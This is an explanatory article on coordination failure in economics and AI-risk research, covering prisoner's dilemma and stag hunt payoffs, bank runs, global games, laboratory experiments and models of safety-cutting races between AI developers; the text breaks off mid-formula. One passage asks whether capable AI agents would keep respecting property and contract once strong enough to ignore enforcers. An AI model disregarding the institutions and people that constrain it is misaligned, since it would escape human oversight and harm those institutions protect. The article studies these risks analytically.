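# Coordination failure and institutions in economics and AI-risk research

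## The basic games and the two meanings of coordination failure

In economics and game theory, a coordination failure occurs when people, firms or states choose separately and end up with a result that is worse for all of them, by their own judgment, than another they could have reached. Economists use the idea to explain recessions and bank runs. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI use it to explain why companies might build risky systems faster than any of them thinks wise.

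Suppose two AI developers are each about to release a new model. Each would spend another six months testing if the other did too. Neither expects the other to wait, so both release now, though each would have preferred that both wait. A similar situation arose in 2026. In June the AI company Anthropic wrote, in a post that the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted, that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which acknowledged that slowing down alone was not viable for any lab. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma".

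Anthropic's statement describes a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because it describes a company that would stop if the others stopped. The two games call for different remedies.

In game theory, a game is a description of who is choosing (the players), what each of them can choose, and how much each values every possible result. A payoff is a number that records how much a player values a result, taking into account everything the player cares about, including money. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be very bad for every player. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off.

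### Two games that look alike

Here is the prisoner's dilemma with the two developers as players. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the developer choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to its rival.

| | Rival tests longer | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Test longer** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Release early** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call testing longer "cooperating" and releasing early "defecting", and they have names for the four payoffs. The temptation (T) is 5, the reward for mutual cooperation (R) is 3, the punishment for mutual defection (P) is 1, and the sucker's payoff (S), for cooperating alone, is 0. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

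If the rival tests longer, a developer gets 5 by releasing early and 3 by testing longer. If the rival releases early, the developer gets 1 by releasing early and 0 by testing longer. Releasing early is better either way, so both developers do it and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested longer. Both releasing early is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of a prosecutor who tempts two prisoners to inform on each other.

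The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, sets the value of a hare at 3, a share of the stag at 4, and a failed stag hunt at 0. With the developers in place of the hunters:

| | Rival tests longer | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Test longer** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
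| **Release early** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now the best choice depends on what the rival does. Releasing yields 3 either way, while testing yields 4 if the rival also tests and 0 if the rival releases. So the game has two equilibria, and each player prefers the one in which both test.

The difference is clearest in the effect of assurance, meaning good evidence that the other side will cooperate. Suppose a developer believes that its rival will test longer with probability p. In the stag hunt, testing is worth 4p and releasing early is worth 3, so the developer tests whenever p is above three quarters. An inspection scheme that raises p above that threshold is enough to make the developer test, without any punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, releasing early gains the developer 2 if the rival tests and 1 if it does not, or 1 + p on average. Assurance makes matters worse there, because the developer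 gains more from releasing early the surer it is that its rival will test.

Developers won't necessarily trust each other in the stag hunt either. A developer with no idea what its rival will do puts p at one half, expects a payoff of 2 from testing and 3 from releasing, and so releases. Game theorists call an equilibrium "risk-dominant" when playing its action is the better choice under that even uncertainty. In this table, the bad equilibrium, in which both developers release, is risk-dominant.

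It is often hard to tell from what people say which game they think they are in. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In both tables, the best reply to a rival who races is to race. The tables differ in the best reply to a rival who stops, a case Bessent did not address.

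### The strict sense and the broad sense

Most economists today use coordination failure to mean the bad equilibrium of the stag hunt and similar games. In this strict sense, a group is stuck in one equilibrium although another would be better for all of them. Tyran's encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure* attributes this to uncertainty about what others will do, not to a conflict of interest. It classes the prisoner's dilemma separately as a "cooperation problem", but gives an example in which raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 1 to 3 is enough to turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Likewise, in the stag hunt above, the good equilibrium disappears if a developer's payoff for releasing early against a patient rival rises from 3 to 5.

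The strict sense is fairly recent. According to Howitt (2001), in *Coordination Failures*, Keynesian economists had used the phrase for markets whose prices and wages fail to adjust to levels at which everyone who wants to trade can do so. It took on its present meaning in the 1980s, notably through Cooper and John (1988), whose *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* studied games in which each player wants to do more when the others do more. Howitt has some reservations about the change. In any equilibrium the players have correctly anticipated one another, which already takes impressive coordination, and he finds it odd to assume that people manage this yet cannot agree on the better equilibrium.

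Writers on AI risk mostly use "coordination failure" more broadly, to mean any outcome of separate choices that all parties would give up for another feasible one, so the prisoner's dilemma counts. The AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* is typical, covering any game in which rational agents together produce an outcome that none of them wants. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) diagnoses coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, and one of its conditions is that all parties would do better under joint restraint.

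That condition is hard to meet. If one developer expects to win the race and would rather win than see everyone slow down, the situation is a conflict, not a coordination failure in either sense. *The Tragedy of Productivity* concedes that a likely winner may see the race as a rational pursuit of dominance, but replies that the winner of a hasty race faces the same catastrophe as the losers, and that nobody knows beforehand who will win. This reply is convincing only if the chance of catastrophe is large.

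The same quantity determines which of the two tables applies. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models two rivals deciding whether to build superhuman AI. If neither builds, both get 0. A rival that builds alone gains W if it keeps control of the system, and everyone loses D if it does not. If the probability of losing control is q, building against a rival who has paused has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than pausing when q exceeds W/(W + D). Below this threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 10 percent if D is nine times W, and 50 percent if they are equal.

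Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a much richer model, where two firms can change their speed at any moment and a disaster would end the profits of both. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are equilibria in a middle range, and restraint is the only equilibrium when the risk is high.

So calling a situation a prisoner's dilemma is partly an empirical claim about how much danger the players perceive. Two developers with different estimates of q may be playing different games. If the ratio of W to D is one to nine, a developer that puts q at 20 percent would stop if it were assured that its rival would stop too, but a rival that puts q at 1 percent would continue even with that assurance.

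### What repetition changes

Both tables assume that the players meet only once. Developers, states and traders usually meet again, so a player can punish a defection later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described a strategy of permanent retaliation in his comments on Flood's report of the 1950 experiment, and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. Game theorists now call this strategy Grim. A player using it cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.

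Whether Grim holds cooperation together depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can stand for impatience, for the chance that there will be a next round, or for both. Suppose the rival plays Grim. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A player who defects gets T once and then, since the rival never forgives, P in every later round:

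T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With the payoffs in the first table, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A player who gives the next round at least half the weight of this one has no reason to defect first. The threat is also believable, because once both players expect defection forever, defecting is each player's best reply.

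Defecting forever remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The repeated game therefore has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and Skyrms concludes that repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where the players again face the problem of trust. Suppose a player thinks the rival is either playing Grim or always defecting. At δ = 0.5, the player should cooperate only if certain that the rival is playing Grim. At δ = 0.6, a one-in-two chance is enough, and at δ = 0.8, a one-in-seven chance is enough.

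Behavior in the laboratory roughly matches these numbers. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 subjects played prisoner's dilemmas of uncertain length against a succession of partners. By the seventh partner, 49 percent of subjects cooperated in the opening round where the discount factor was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, against 14 percent where it was not. Where cooperation also passed the stricter even-chance test, the figure was 56 percent. The prospect of future rounds therefore has a large effect, but close to half the subjects still defected in games where they could have sustained cooperation. Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible, but whether subjects cooperate then depends on what they expect their partners to do.

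### Focal points and institutions

Players sometimes expect one another to choose an outcome only because it stands out. Such an outcome is called a focal point. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea in 1960, asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth works as a meeting place because each person can guess that the other will think of it, even though meeting there is no more valuable than meeting elsewhere.

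Focal points matter most when there are several good equilibria and the players disagree about which is best. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who prefer different pubs but would much rather drink together than apart. Meeting at either pub would be a good outcome, but they may still end up in separate ones. Tyran would call this miscoordination because the outcome is not an equilibrium. Developers who all wanted to slow down could fail in the same way if they disagreed about how much to slow down and who should do so first.

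Other expectations need more support than prominence gives, and institutions provide it. An institution is a lasting set of rules, with the expectations and enforcement that make people follow them. Property law and courts are examples. Scholars understand institutions in two ways. The economist Douglass North defined them as the rules of the game in a society. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, points out that North took those rules as given from outside and then worked out how people would play under them. In the first table, for example, a regulator could impose a fine of 3 for early release. The payoff for releasing early would then fall from 5 to 2 if the rival tested longer, and from 1 to −2 if the rival also released early, so testing longer would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

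That account doesn't explain why the regulator collects the fine. On the other view, an institution is an equilibrium in which inspectors, police and judges are also players. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, illustrate this with traffic. Americans drive on the right because they expect others to, and the written rule works mainly by setting that expectation. A law that put women on the right and men on the left would be just as easy to write, but nobody would follow it. Greif and Kingston treat the two views as complements but prefer the equilibrium view on enforcement. They are right to prefer it, because a rule that nobody has reason to enforce will not change behavior.

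AI companies' proposals in June 2026 reflected both ideas. Anthropic wanted systems that would let developers verify one another's restraint, which would remedy a stag hunt. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's demand for outside rules fits it better than Anthropic's proposal.

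The choice between the two views of institutions becomes urgent when some of the players are AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and can deal with people and other systems. If property and contract hold only because a stronger party imposes them, they last until an agent is strong enough to ignore that party. But even a very capable agent might have reason to respect them if each participant does better by doing so as long as the others do. Three questions follow. How do economists' models differ from those of AI-risk researchers, and what do the differences imply? How do institutions sustain cooperation? And would advanced AI agents keep such institutions and continue to include humans in them?

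## How economists model coordination failure

Economists built most of their models of coordination failure to explain slumps, bank panics and poverty traps. By the mid-1980s they had several models that looked unrelated. One was about searching for trading partners, another about imperfect information, and another about increasing returns to scale. Cooper and John showed that the same two features cause coordination failure in all of them.

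### Complementarity and spillovers

In their game, identical players each choose a level of effort, which can stand for hours worked, output or investment. Let V(eᵢ, e) be the payoff of a player who chooses eᵢ while everyone else chooses e. There are positive spillovers if V rises with e, so a player benefits when the others raise their effort. There is strategic complementarity if a rise in e increases the return on a player's own extra effort (∂²V/∂eᵢ∂e > 0), so the player's best effort rises with everyone else's.

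The two AI developers from the earlier tables show the difference between spillover and complementarity. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer is always better off if its rival tests longer, which is a spillover, but this doesn't make testing longer more attractive to the developer itself. In the stag hunt it does, so there is complementarity.

Cooper and John find the equilibria by plotting a player's best effort against the effort of everyone else. Wherever this curve meets the 45-degree line, there is a symmetric equilibrium, because each player's best reply is to match the others' effort. A flat or falling curve can meet the line only once. For there to be several equilibria, the curve has to rise, which is why complementarity is necessary. It also has to rise at least as steeply as the line somewhere, so a weak response to others' effort is not enough.

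Suppose, for example, that firms respond to one another's output like this:

| Output of every other firm | A firm's best output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 35 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 65 |
| 80 | 80 |

The model has equilibria at output levels of 20, 50 and 80, and the middle one is unstable. If firms expect an output of 40, each produces 35, which leads the others to cut back further, and output falls to 20. If they expect 60, output rises to 80.

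Which equilibrium is better depends on spillovers, not on complementarity alone. If spillovers are positive and the other firms raise their output from 20 to 80, a firm that stayed at 20 would be better off than before. It chooses to move to 80 because that is better still. Every firm therefore prefers the high equilibrium, but none will leave the low one on its own.

Even the high equilibrium is not the best the firms could do. At 80, each firm has already chosen its most profitable output, so producing slightly more would cost it almost nothing and would benefit the other firms. All of them would therefore prefer that everyone produce a little more than 80, but each would then want to cut back. Being stuck at 20 instead of 80 is a coordination failure in the strict sense, and confidence that others will produce more can fix it. The failure to go above 80 is a coordination failure only in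 the broad sense. Confidence can't fix it because it is a collective-action problem, in which each firm gains by leaving the cost of a shared benefit to others.

Complementarity also magnifies shocks. If the slope of the curve at a stable equilibrium is ρ, a shock to one firm changes total output by 1/(1 − ρ) times that firm's initial response. In the example, the slope near 80 is 0.75, so if a shock initially makes one firm cut its output by 1, total output falls by 4. The same mechanism can help a government. Lecture slides from Reed College illustrate how a temporary policy that lifts the curve far enough can move the economy from the low equilibrium to the high one, where it stays after the policy ends.

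In 1989, Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied this kind of reasoning to poor countries. They modeled the "big push", an older idea that a country may industrialize only if many sectors modernize together. A shoe factory, for example, can cover its large fixed cost only if enough people can afford shoes, and its own workers spend most of their wages on other things. In their model, this dependence alone doesn't create a trap. If a factory affects other sectors only through its profits, one that would lose money on its own also lowers national income, which makes further investment less attractive. The trap appears when even an unprofitable factory helps other sectors, for instance by paying higher wages than farms do or by sharing the cost of a railway. In a separate paper, Shleifer and Vishny found that a rise in one firm's profit can raise total income by more than the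 profit itself. Firms ignore this effect when they decide what to build, and under reasonable conditions they invest too little.

### A bank run in small numbers

The best-known model of a coordination failure comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983), which explains why a sound bank can fail merely because its depositors expect it to. The numbers here come from a later exposition, *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007).

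A hundred people each have $1 to invest. The investment returns $2 at date 2, but only the original $1 if they withdraw at date 1. Twenty-five of them will need their money at date 1, but nobody knows in advance who. A bank takes all the deposits, invests them, and promises each depositor a choice of $1.28 at date 1 or $1.813 at date 2. Cautious people prefer this to holding the investment themselves, because they get more if they need their money early.

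If only the 25 who need money withdraw it, the bank liquidates $32 of its investments to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives the other 75 depositors $1.813 each. But the amount left for those who wait depends on how many others withdraw:

| Depositors who withdraw at date 1 | Payment to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 60 | $1.16 |
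| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

A depositor who doesn't need the money should wait if no more than 56 people will withdraw, and should join the queue if more than that will. So there are two equilibria. In one, only the 25 who need the money withdraw. In the other, everyone rushes to the bank, which pays about 78 people in full before it runs out of money. The run destroys wealth because the bank has to abandon investments that would have doubled. Before depositors know their places in the queue, each is worse off facing a run than having no bank.

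Almost anything can start a run if enough depositors see it and know that the others see it too. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance. Even readers who know it is false may withdraw their money because they expect others to believe it. Diamond also suggests, more lightly, that a bank should have a large lobby to keep queues off the street, where passersby might mistake them for a run.

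One remedy is for the bank to announce that it will pay only the first 25 people in the queue. Everyone else is then sure of $1.813 at date 2, so nobody has a reason to panic and the bank never has to turn anyone away. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will really need their money. If the number might be 20 or 35, a limit of 25 will sometimes shut out people who need their money.

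Deposit insurance avoids this difficulty. If the government guarantees both payments however many people withdraw, a depositor who can wait chooses between $1.813 for waiting and $1.28 for withdrawing early. Waiting is better even if everyone else panics. Since all the patient depositors reason this way, the run doesn't happen and the government pays nothing.

The guarantee has this effect only if depositors believe it. If all 100 people withdrew, the bank would owe $128 and have only $100, so someone would have to supply the other $28. A private insurer would need to hold reserves against that possibility. A government can raise the money through taxes, including taxes on the people who have just withdrawn, which Diamond and Dybvig argue gives it a natural advantage as the insurer. In the simple case, where the number of people with a genuine need is fixed, even a very wasteful tax would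 do, because the government never has to collect it. They compare the government's role as insurer to its role in enforcing contracts, which also provides a framework for private business to run smoothly.

When the number of genuine withdrawals varies, the government has to raise some taxes to fund deposit insurance, and those taxes can distort the economy. Diamond and Dybvig's model also leaves out risky lending. A manager whose depositors no longer worry about the bank's health has more reason to gamble with their money, so Diamond and Dybvig expected insurance to need regulation alongside it. The insurer does not always have to be a government. In *Bank Runs and Privately Funded Solutions*, Turdaliev and Zhang (2024) extended the model and found that when runs are unlikely, privately funded insurance can do better than contracts that rule runs out. They also found that the best form of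 insurance depends on how costly it is to liquidate investments early.

### Why players may settle on the safer equilibrium

Diamond and Dybvig did not try to predict when a run would occur. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) attribute this kind of gap to two convenient assumptions. The first is that everyone knows the economic facts and knows that everyone else knows them. The second is that in equilibrium everyone is certain what the others will do. If each player instead has slightly different private information, there is often only one equilibrium. Economists call a model with such private information a global game. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) introduced the method in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*.

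In a simple model of coordination failure, two players each decide whether to invest in a project. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if the other stays out. When both players know θ, both invest if it is above 1, and neither invests if it is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does, and both players prefer the first.

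Now suppose that each player has only a private estimate of θ, with a small random error. A player whose estimate is below 0 will stay out whatever the other does. A player whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks that the other's estimate is as likely to be below 0 as above it. There is then at least an even chance that the other will stay out, so investing loses on average. The same is true for estimates slightly above 0. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, this first step rules out investing for any estimate below about 0.15.

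Each player can work out that the other has reasoned this far. So a player whose estimate is 0.15 again faces at least an even chance that the other will stay out, and should stay out too. The next two steps raise the threshold to about 0.25 and 0.31. The same argument also works downward from 1. A player whose estimate is above 1 will invest whatever the other does, which makes investing the better choice for estimates down to about 0.85, then 0.75, then 0.69. The two thresholds meet at 0.5, so each player invests if their estimate is above one half and otherwise stays out.

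If the other player is equally likely to invest or stay out, the expected payoff from investing is θ − ½. Choosing the better action at these odds always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that this equilibrium is selected in all two-player games with two actions as the players' observation errors shrink toward zero. If θ is 0.4, the players stay out even though they would each gain 0.4 if both invested and both are nearly certain of this.

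The developers in the stag hunt would do no better. Both would release early if they were slightly unsure of the payoffs and saw even a remote chance that either choice could be right whatever the rival did. Testing together is worth 4 to each of them, but they would choose it only if it were worth more than 6. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect the worse outcome even among players who understand the game perfectly.

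Morris and Shin extend the result to large groups. Each player should act as if the share of others who invest were equally likely to be anything from none to all. They also use global games to explain why markets sometimes react strongly when a central banker repeats what everyone already knows. Each listener to a public statement knows what the others have heard, which matters a great deal to anyone trying to guess what they will do.

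The experimental evidence on global games is mixed. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* (Harrison and Jara-Moroni, 2020) describes the support for the theory as strong. But *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (Ioannou and Makris, 2019) found that a model in which players are unsure how many others are taking part predicted behavior better. An experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio, described in the survey *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), challenges the theory more directly. Subjects in groups of eight played 75 stag hunts in which mutual cooperation always paid 1 while the payoff of the safe action changed at random. Even when the safe action paid more than one half and was therefore risk-dominant, 65 percent of choices were cooperative in the first ten rounds and about 90 percent in the last ten. The subjects knew that they would keep meeting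 the same seven people, which probably helped them cooperate. Risk dominance seems to be a reasonable way to predict what strangers will do when they meet once, but a poor one when people have time to build trust.

### The minimum-effort experiments

Larger groups have a harder time. van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a game in which a group does only as well as its least hard-working member. Each subject chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned

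$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

Some of the resulting payoffs are:

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | $0.70 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone prefers the equilibrium in which all choose 7. Nobody can gain by shirking while the others choose 7, so the players have no conflict of interest.

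In groups of 14 to 16, subjects' effort choices varied widely at first, then fell quickly toward the minimum. Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that 72 percent had reached an effort of 1 by the tenth round. When the experimenters then removed the cost of effort, 84 percent immediately chose an effort of 7, and 96 percent had reached it by the fifth round, so the subjects evidently understood the game. But when the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent were at an effort of 1 within five rounds.

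Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When the same two people stayed together, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but choices showed no clear trend when the experimenters changed the pairs every round.

Group size matters so much because high effort pays off only if everyone chooses it. Suppose each player chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if all the others do the same and $0.10 if anyone does not, while choosing 1 always pays $0.70. Choosing 7 is therefore worth the risk only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will choose it. In a pair, that means being at least 50 percent sure of one partner. In a group of 15, a player has to be about 95 percent sure of each of the other 14. Crawford adds that in a large group the best equilibrium is also fragile once reached, because if one person switches to a lower effort, high effort becomes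 a mistake for everyone else.

Other researchers repeated the experiment with groups of 6 to 14 and found the same decline, but they also found many ways to prevent it. Higher rewards for the best outcome and a lower cost of effort both help. Devetag and Ortmann also describe work by Roberto Weber in which groups that started small and grew slowly kept up their good results, provided that newcomers learned the group's history. In *Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers* (2024), Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller had 718 people aged 9 to 18 play a coordination game. They found that smaller groups coordinated better, but found no robust effect of age.

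Communication can reduce coordination failure even when messages are free and non-binding. In a stag hunt that Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran in 1992, coordination failure was widespread without communication, still significant when one player could send a message, and absent when both could. Even a message stating only the number a player intended to choose helped larger groups coordinate in the minimum-effort game. In Jordi Brandts and David Cooper's 2007 experiments with managers and employees, managers' messages to employees raised effort more than higher bonuses did.

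Talk is less useful when a player could gain by lying. In the developers' stag hunt, a developer that plans to release early gets 3 whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to promise falsely that it will test. If it got 3.5 for releasing early against a rival that tests, the game would still be a stag hunt, but a developer that planned to release early would want its rival to believe it would test. The game theorist Robert Aumann conjectured that promises would have less effect in games of this kind, and Devetag and Ortmann report two experiments that support the conjecture.

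Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because people outside can usually talk, observe one another and try again. This is persuasive for small groups that meet often, but less so for thousands of depositors or firms that never meet. They also note in their survey that researchers have done little to check how well these experiments match real situations.

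### What the models hold fixed

Recent economic work covers both senses of coordination failure. Bowles and Chen (2025), in *Environmental Coordination Failures and Institutional Responses*, model environmental damage that people do to one another without paying for it, and compare remedies that rely on markets, governments and civil society, by which they mean lasting personal relationships and concern for others. They also model a "carbon trap" in the adoption of electric vehicles. Such a trap could arise because drivers won't buy electric cars without charging stations, and companies won't build charging stations without electric cars. A temporary subsidy for either might be enough to end it.

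These models all assume that the players and their preferences stay the same. A firm may produce too little and a depositor may lose money, but no player disappears, and no newcomer arrives who can do everything the others do at lower cost. Cooper and John's firms value output the same way in both the low and the high equilibrium, which makes it possible to say that all of them would prefer to move to the high one.

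Diamond and Dybvig's model also assumes that property is secure. Its depositors worry that the bank will run out of money, but not that the bank or the government will keep their deposits. A government that can tax everyone enough to back the guarantee could also expropriate the deposits, taking them without agreed payment. The model works because the government uses its power only to honor the guarantee.

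Finally, people can usually recover from a coordination failure. Subjects in the minimum-effort experiments raised their effort from 1 to 7 as soon as the experimenters changed the payoffs. After ruinous bank runs in the 1930s, the United States introduced federal deposit insurance and then went decades without another general panic. Researchers who study AI risk doubt that every failure would leave people able to learn from it.

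## How AI-risk researchers model a race between developers

In a race model, developers trade safety for speed because the first to finish wins a large prize. Like depositors in a bank run, they can ruin one another without wanting to. In a race, though, a single careless developer can cause a disaster that also destroys the careful ones. Later models often start from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013).

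### Skill, safety and enmity

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

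The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score, which is decisive if teams' capabilities differ by at most 0.1 but rarely matters if they can differ by 10.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

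Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose the same safety level s, and then one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning would rise by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

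**s = µ/(2e)**

If µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both teams chose complete safety, it would be 0.5, so racing leaves both worse off.

Teams would not keep a promise of complete safety, however. Against a rival that takes every precaution, a team does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.54. As in the prisoner's dilemma, being sure of the rival's restraint doesn't make a team restrain itself. Lower enmity does make teams more careful, and if e falls to 0.5, the formula gives s = 1 and the danger disappears.

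### Why more teams and more information can raise the danger

With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra danger matters to the team only when it would have won anyway, which happens less often when there are more teams.

The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 1:

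| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. With two teams and an enmity of 1, for example, a team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of c/2. Even the most capable team possible chooses 0.5, the level every team would choose in ignorance, and weaker teams take fewer precautions to make up for their weakness.

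If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, so the closest races are the most dangerous. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1. If it chose 0.2, the second team could overtake it by taking almost no precautions and would still have some chance of success.

Extra teams can, however, make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

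Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers and joint projects, which reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. They are more cautious about recommending secrecy, which could make it harder for teams to trust each other. In 2024, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modeled how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

### When developers can respond to one another

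The teams in the 2013 model choose once and never find out whether a rival kept a promise, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch and respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, so restraint means keeping pace with safety research. If one firm goes faster, the other can start racing too. This threat can keep both firms restrained, much as the Grim strategy can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

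Secrecy weakens the threat. If a firm's new models become visible only after a delay, a firm that secretly speeds up will have a lasting lead by the time its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough, while at high levels they can sustain it however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by admitting outside evaluators.

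This is compatible with the earlier result that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In the first, teams learn who is ahead before they choose how careful to be. In the second, firms learn whether a rival has broken away from the agreed pace. An evaluator might be able to confirm that a developer is keeping to that pace without telling rivals how good the developer's AI systems are.

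Expectations also matter in the second model. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are better off than if they had raced. If the rival races regardless, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than it would have by racing from the start, so a leader that expects this will race.

A firm that is behind in the race has its own reasons to hurry, and there is some evidence that people in that position do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development always earns more in the round, but it raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. The race lasts nine rounds on average. When people played a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised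 AI Race Experiment* (2026), they responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

The study also included an evolutionary model, in which more successful strategies spread through a population. Han and co-authors had already applied this kind of model to AI races. A few simple strategies that depended on the opponent's behavior were enough to reproduce what the players did. But in Domingos and Han's game, a disaster ruins only the company that took the risk, so the results are better evidence about how people behave under competitive pressure than about how they would treat a danger to everyone.

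### How much faster a race might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing with the pace developers would choose together. In the model, three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they reach it in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

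The difference comes from how a lab weighs one more month of delay. Let V be the amount by which a month's delay by all N labs reduces the risk. (Strictly, V is a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the rate of catastrophe added up over time.) A lab that delays alone gets only V/N of this reduction. It also receives its payoff later, which costs it r, and it becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if

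**V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

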